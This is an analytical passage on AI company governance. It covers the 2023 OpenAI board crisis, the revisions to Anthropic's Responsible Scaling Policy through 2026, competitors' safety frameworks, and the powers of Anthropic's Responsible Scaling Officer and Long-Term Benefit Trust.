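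Besides vetoing a release, the directors could stop any model, change the company's strategy or dismiss its chief executive. Their legal duty was to the mission rather than to investors. On paper, the board was more secure than any bank's risk officer.

Outsiders had few ways to enforce the mission. Charities are overseen mainly by state attorneys general, who would first need to find out that something was wrong. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from the original non-profit structure. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its obligations.

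The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified at that trial that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", according to Robertson and Lopatto's coverage of the trial for The Verge. The directors could have stopped ChatGPT's release if they had known about it beforehand.

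OpenAI's deployment safety board, the nearest thing the company had to a risk officer, was supposed to review models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need this review, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. If Murati's account is right, a false statement about legal advice could have been enough to bypass the review.

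### November 2023

The board had six members. Altman ran the business with Greg Brockman, who was both board chair and company president. Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI.

In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had thought for at least a year about replacing Altman, but waited until departures left a board majority that was not "obviously friendly with Sam". By his account, after discussions with the three outside directors, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He did not send the memo to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

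On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he then quit as president.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was legally defensible because the directors served the mission and not the company's survival, but employees took her to mean that the board might accept the loss of everything they had built. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would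 quit.

The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, the others were more supportive, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. On Sunday the board confirmed the dismissal and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced a new subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff would not have had to start from scratch.

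That day employees circulated a letter calling on the board's directors to resign and bring Altman back, and warning that the signatories might otherwise leave for Microsoft. By 5:10 pm in New York, 738 of about 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 signatures, or 97% of employees, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody seriously doubted that most of the staff had signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed.

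Many employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Press reports during the crisis suggested that the sale might not go ahead without Altman. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and fear of losing money all gave employees a reason to sign, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing equity. Other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

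On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. The directors had kept their legal powers throughout, but within five days of dismissing Altman they reversed the decision and most of them gave up their seats.

### What the review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings and put Altman back on the board.

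WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It concluded that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The directors moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

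A committee of the new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. But Sutskever's testimony supports much of the review's criticism. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", and admitted relying on Murati's account without checking it with other people named in the memo.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product, and there is no good evidence that they were. But part of their distrust of Altman concerned safety procedures. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about the review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Under questioning two years later, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review. If a board depends on the chief executive to tell it whether safety checks took place, losing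 trust in that person is a safety problem, even if the board isn't worried about any particular model.

### Did the power fail, or did the board misuse it?

Some people conclude from the crisis that legal control gives little power when staff and capital can leave. OpenAI's board controlled the company's code, contracts and name, but it could not make researchers come to work or make Microsoft supply more computing power. Accepting the company's destruction would not have improved safety much either, because the same people would probably have continued the same research at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them.

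If this is right, a better document would not have helped, because staff could still resign en masse even if the charter gave the risk officer a veto and a special share protected it. The solution would have to come from outside the company, for example a rule that still applied to the researchers at their next employer.

The alternative explanation is that the board had a sound power and used it badly. It gave employees almost no reasons, so they had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. It made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend its decision to fire him. Toner later complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had investigated first, published its evidence and secured the support of a few senior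 people might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

The directors had some reason for secrecy, however. Warning Microsoft or beginning an open inquiry would have given Altman time to organise, as Sutskever feared. Their main difficulty was that they knew too little about the company to make a strong case quickly. A board with its own staff, regular private meetings with a risk officer and direct access to safety reviews would have had less need to rely on one executive's screenshots.

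The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost so fast. A more careful board might also have lost, because Microsoft could have made the same offer and the share sale would still have been pending. It might have negotiated Altman's departure, or it might only have lasted a few weeks longer.

OpenAI's directors had full legal control and still had to reverse their decision to dismiss the chief executive, so legal control is not enough by itself. This one case can't show which factor was decisive, because too many things happened at once and there was no similar company for comparison, where a careful board dismissed a popular chief executive under the same pressure.

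The crisis was also a poor test of a release veto. Dismissing the chief executive threatened employees' jobs, shares and loyalties, while delaying a model for three months would have affected them much less. Fewer people would probably resign over a delay, especially if the risk officer could point to a specific danger. By the end of 2023, no major AI company's board was publicly known to have blocked a finished model that management wanted to release.

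## Public commitments tied to capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or hold back a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was meant to settle arguments about delay before a model was finished.

With a threshold commitment like this, the risk officer only has to find that the model has reached the threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, because the company has already announced what happens next. The officer doesn't have to persuade the chief executive that a delay is worth three months of revenue. A chief executive who wants to go ahead anyway must dispute the finding or break a promise that staff, customers and journalists can read.

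The chief executive may still influence whether a model is found to have reached a capability threshold, and the company may rewrite its commitment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this finding together, under a procedure quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The burden of proof also matters. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that each new model was far enough below the thresholds, so inconclusive tests counted in favor of caution. This worked roughly as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with stricter protections without having established that they were necessary.

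### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust.

| Version | In force from | Main effect on pausing and precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
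| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise but makes tests and safeguards more flexible |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the security standard that was about to apply |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Ends the promise to pause regardless of competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
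| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI-accelerated research |

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed not to move up a level until the safeguards for that level were ready. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

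In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced many fixed requirements with judgment. For example, it no longer had to run tests specified in advance or use a set share of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. A model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is reasonable, but a risk officer can enforce a fixed test more easily than a judgment, especially one the chief executive helps make.

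Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. As part of its remedy for the missed deadline, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it considered rushed tests worse.

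Not all of the later changes weakened the policy. For example, Anthropic had previously set the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons at significant help for a team making weapons that could cause harm "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the harm required to a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 but raised the ability required, so a model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It is hard to say whether a given model would cross the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

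### The security change of May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These included a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. Version 2.2 of the policy, which had taken effect eight days earlier, narrowed that standard.

Before version 2.2, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic made the change by amending a footnote and called it minor.

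Anthropic gave two reasons. The standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing a model. Both points are plausible, but an insider who published the stolen weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't fix that afterwards as it could a jailbreak.

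The timing is more troubling than the reasoning. Anthropic had promised a level of security in advance so that it would not have to decide how much was enough while a valuable model was waiting for release. It then revised that level about a week before it applied. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but a risk officer relying on the old wording would have lost the argument about insiders without any dispute over what the model could do.

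### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the entire policy containing that threshold.

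Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company acting responsibly on its own may not produce a good result for everyone. The argument goes like this:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
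3. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence everyone else.
4. A pause by one careful company could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally."

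A pause by Anthropic should slow progress at the frontier if the company is ahead, because rivals would have less to copy and less reason to hurry, but it may change little if Anthropic is one of several roughly equal developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead makes it easier to pull other companies towards good practices "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

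Anthropic tries to deal with this in Appendix A of the policy, where it promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
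- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

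These promises don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, where there are several close competitors and at least one is careless. They also reverse the burden of proof. Uncertainty about a model led to stricter safeguards under version 2.0, but Appendix A lets Anthropic continue when it is uncertain about competitors. A risk officer can test the company's own models, but has little access to a rival's unreleased models or security.

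### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics say a promise means little if a company keeps it only until it becomes a burden. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that nobody had to lie and the reasoning was sound, but the commitment did not survive once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month of the rewrite, and by the end of May it had announced another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. These figures show how much money was at stake, but not that it caused the change.

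Version 3.0 itself contains better evidence for the critics. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up its commitment to pause because it expected the commitment to become harmful, before any pause had shown what rivals would do. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that other companies were building similar models, and a promise to pause had value largely because it would apply when pausing was inconvenient.

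Anthropic had never promised that its Responsible Scaling Policy was permanent. Version 2.0 already included a clause under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic insider, argues that such policies did not need to be ironclad to be useful, since common industry practices could serve as the minimum if governments later wanted strong rules, and voluntary practices might be the best available if they did not.

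In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI tentatively prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

GovAI's preference makes sense for the public, which benefits from knowing what a company will really do, but a risk officer mostly loses from the change. Before February 2026, an officer who found safeguards inadequate could point to a promise to stop. Now the officer has to argue again about whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive can answer that a rival's model is just as dangerous. The current policy puts one check on this marginal risk argument by requiring both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

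### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Anthropic's original policy became a model for much of the industry. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

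The Seoul promise has no exception for competition. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the agreement is voluntary. A company can therefore relax its framework and still say it is keeping the promise.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows the company to reduce its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

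Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little good unless other developers also adopted them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. It did not commit to announcing adjustments to its safeguards or to remaining more careful than the least careful company.

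| Framework | When competition matters | Main limit on relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Most promises to delay depend on what competitors have | The board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
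| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None stated |

OpenAI's clause is probably the most useful of the three to a risk officer, because it sets a requirement and management must justify any exception. But "more protective than the rival" is easy to meet if the rival has almost no protections. If several companies have similar clauses, each reduction can also justify the next, because one company can lower its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival and a third can then cite both.

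### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the most serious threshold in its policy, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than a company can test for them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has met the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It has also met the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

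The policy gives an example of what "twice" means. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

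Anthropic had narrowed the definition in July. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research twice as fast but a chip shortage keeps overall progress at the same pace. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue steadily rather than accelerate. A risk officer could object that AI would still be doing much of the research, and that progress might jump when the shortage ended.

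*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with two later amendments. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current models.

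The finding was a close call. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

Counting expectations as well as observations lets the policy take effect before the risk is taken, whereas test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a test. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. The duty to give investors accurate information may therefore have done as much to make the finding public as the safety policy did.

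### What the threshold required

Version 3.4 sets out these steps for a company that reaches the threshold:

| Subject | What Anthropic planned to do | What it left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fund and complete ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers | Which projects, and how much protection is enough |
| Monitoring | Log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from both staff and models | Which activities are critical |
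| Model behavior | Assess Claude systematically, including by examining its internal workings | What result would justify stopping |
| Misuse | Become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them | How to compare the two |
| Reporting | Publish progress and findings, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer | How much to leave out of the public version |
| Delay | Delay in the two situations in Appendix A, and "strongly consider" a pause in others | Whether the evidence about competitors is clear enough, and whether to pause in any other case |

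None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models simply because it has reached the threshold. The policy recommends more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that even hackers backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Its controls should also stop malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

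An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, would have required more. It had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the minimum requirement was security against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic could use quicker interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance, but otherwise had to restrict its models. An officer who reported in 2025 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold without the required security could have cited a duty to stop. In November 2026, the same finding led to a list of projects and reports.

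The wording also leaves a gap because Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of its overall pace, while several duties apply only to a "highly capable" model. These include the promises in Appendix A and the requirement for a full outside review when a report is heavily redacted. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. It could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet, although the first promise in Appendix A also covers models that it will "imminently" develop.

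One of the policy's deadlines has a similar limitation. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The deadline doesn't apply if Anthropic decides only that research in general is speeding up. Regular risk reports are due every three to six months, so the next one could come as late as February 2027.

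### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November, twenty days after the finding, Amodei announced several restraints that the policy did not require. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

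Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. This commitment applies most directly to the threshold Anthropic had crossed. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

These steps are substantial, but the chief executive decided on them. Amodei presents them as voluntary first moves towards legislation that Anthropic would like to see, and a finding by the Responsible Scaling Officer does not automatically trigger them. The finding may have strengthened the case for them inside the company, but the chief executive could have declined to take any of them without breaking the policy, and could probably end them just as freely. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December.

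Critics mostly thought the restraints were too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. In Häggström's example, six more generations of Claude lead to a dangerous level of ability, and the six waiting periods add 84 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic is asking for more than it will do alone, which is consistent with its argument about collective action and gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can exercise while its rivals carry on.

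Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If so, no threshold commitment by one American company would be enough, however strict.

It is too early to know how well the pause will hold under commercial pressure. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have expected the pause to cost little, or taken it as a sign of how powerful the next models were. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had already accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to potential investors as a competitive advantage,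 according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Whether or not he is right, a finding that AI is accelerating a company's research is good news for some shareholders, so it is easier for a risk officer to report than a finding that forces the company to give up a product.

Anthropic's voluntary restraints would face a harder test if a rival took its customers while Anthropic's next model was awaiting release. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to produce a framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That framework could turn the restraints into rules that a risk officer can invoke.

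### How well companies keep their promises

An older and broader set of promises dates from 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

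The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also score zero. The low scores don't prove that the companies broke their promises, but outsiders usually couldn't tell whether they had kept them, which is nearly as unhelpful to a risk officer who hopes public embarrassment will enforce a commitment.

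A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assessed the promises in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%.

Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified a capability threshold at which it would pause development. Without such a threshold, a risk officer can report that a model has become more dangerous, but the company has to decide each time whether to stop.

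The criteria also include having an executive risk officer. A company can earn credit for describing this post in its framework, though evidence from banks suggests the post achieves little without real power. The scores are demanding by design, because the researchers borrowed standards from industries with decades of accident data. A score of 35% is best read as a measure of how far the documents are from mature risk management, and it doesn't measure how carefully the company behaves.

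### Did the promises force real security work?

The best argument for threshold commitments is that they push a company to prepare safeguards before it reaches the threshold. If a release depends on having certain safeguards, the teams building them can ask for engineers and computing power, and product managers have a reason to help. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it as a past success of its policy.

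ASL-3 supports this claim fairly well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it already had classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), a programme that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and controls against theft in place. It might have built some of these anyway, since customers value security too, but few customers would have asked for filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, which suggests that the requirement was having an effect, because a company has little reason to adjust a rule that doesn't constrain it.

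Since version 3.0, Anthropic has relied more on a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters than all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. It built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of outsiders' searches between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. Still, it is a specific piece of work with a date, and most companies' promises have neither.

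The roadmap gives the risk officer less leverage than ASL-3 did. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". If it misses one, it has to explain the miss in its next risk report but can still release the model on schedule.

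## Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy leaves more to judgment than it did in 2023, so the people who make those judgments matter more. The company has a named officer for this, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), has the right to elect most of the company's board of directors. This arrangement is the fullest attempt so far to give an AI company's risk officer the kind of backing from the board that a bank's risk officer has.

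### What the officer can decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer's most important duty is to approve decisions about developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks whether the work gets enough resources, receives reports of breaches, and decides how to interpret the policy.

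The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as a partnership to offer a model through another company, but apparently can't stop Anthropic from signing one. That limit could matter a lot, because a contract that promises a customer the next model by March creates pressure to release it untested.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

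Ordinarily, neither the board nor the trust has to agree to this decision. They normally hear about it afterwards, when the chief executive and the RSO send them the report and the internal criticism. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, so the decision shouldn't come as a complete surprise.

The exception is a decision in which the marginal risk argument plays a major role. Either body can then refuse to approve the risk report, and this is the only decision about a model that the trust can veto under the policy. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", but the RSO has a good claim to, since interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties.

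The RSO can also trigger a full outside review alone in one situation. Anthropic must get one when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI-accelerated research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide, without the others, that the public version omits too much.

### What the policy leaves open

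Anthropic promises to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy has no rule on who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, how long they serve or who sets their pay. Anthropic could therefore replace the officer without breaking any commitment in the policy. The policy also doesn't give the officer a right to meet the directors without the chief executive. The Basel principles cover most of these points for banks.

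The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block approval. But a chief executive could argue that the two have a joint duty to reach a decision, and that an employee can't block the company indefinitely.

Anthropic has given the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to co-founders. Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. The person who leads a company's research has an interest in continuing it, and a bank that followed the Basel principles would avoid combining such a role with risk oversight.

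A co-founder serving as RSO also has a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the November 2026 flotation price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 1%, the co-founder would lose about $200 million on paper. About $40 million of that would come from the fifth they have not pledged to give away.

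A co-founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer is much harder to push aside than Paul Moore was at HBOS or Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers. A co-founder knows the chief executive well, has a following among the staff and has a say in how the founders vote. Such an officer therefore probably has more power than the policy gives the post, but less independence than a bank would require. If Anthropic later gave the job to an ordinary employee, the new officer would have to rely on the written rules.

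The legal basis for those rules is weak. The board can change the policy that gives the RSO this power, so the power is roughly as durable as the board resolution in the earlier comparison of vetoes. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for ignoring the framework it files, but Anthropic notes that it deals with some of the law's requirements in separate documents. Releasing a model without the RSO's approval would therefore not necessarily break state law.

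### How staff can report a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic is breaking its policy can report it anonymously or by name, and can choose who receives the report. The options include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and document its findings.

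The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those Anthropic found unsubstantiated. It must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The quarterly update is useful because management can't keep a complaint from the directors merely by rejecting it. But if a complaint concerns a model due out next week, the board may not hear about it until after the release.

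Staff can also check the company's claims against its risk report. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with few redactions. Until July 2026 Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share that widely in a company growing so quickly. Two hundred readers is still far more than at most companies, and it would be hard to mislead all of them about a test result.

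The reporting channels would give an overruled RSO limited help. An officer who reported that the chief executive had released a model without approval could expect protection from retaliation, and the report would reach the board. But an officer who only kept refusing to approve models would have reported nothing, so Anthropic could replace them without that counting as retaliation for a report. California's whistleblower rules have much the same gap.

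### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that directors answer only to stockholders, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic wanted a stockholder with different motives, so it created a special share, Class T, and gave it to five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when two of the original five left. Trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The consultation lets management give its views on who joins, but a trustee who wants another term mainly needs the support of the other trustees.

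The Class T share let the trust elect a number of directors that Morley and colleagues describe as gradually increasing. By 2026 it was four of seven. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed the board as it stood in early October:

| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |
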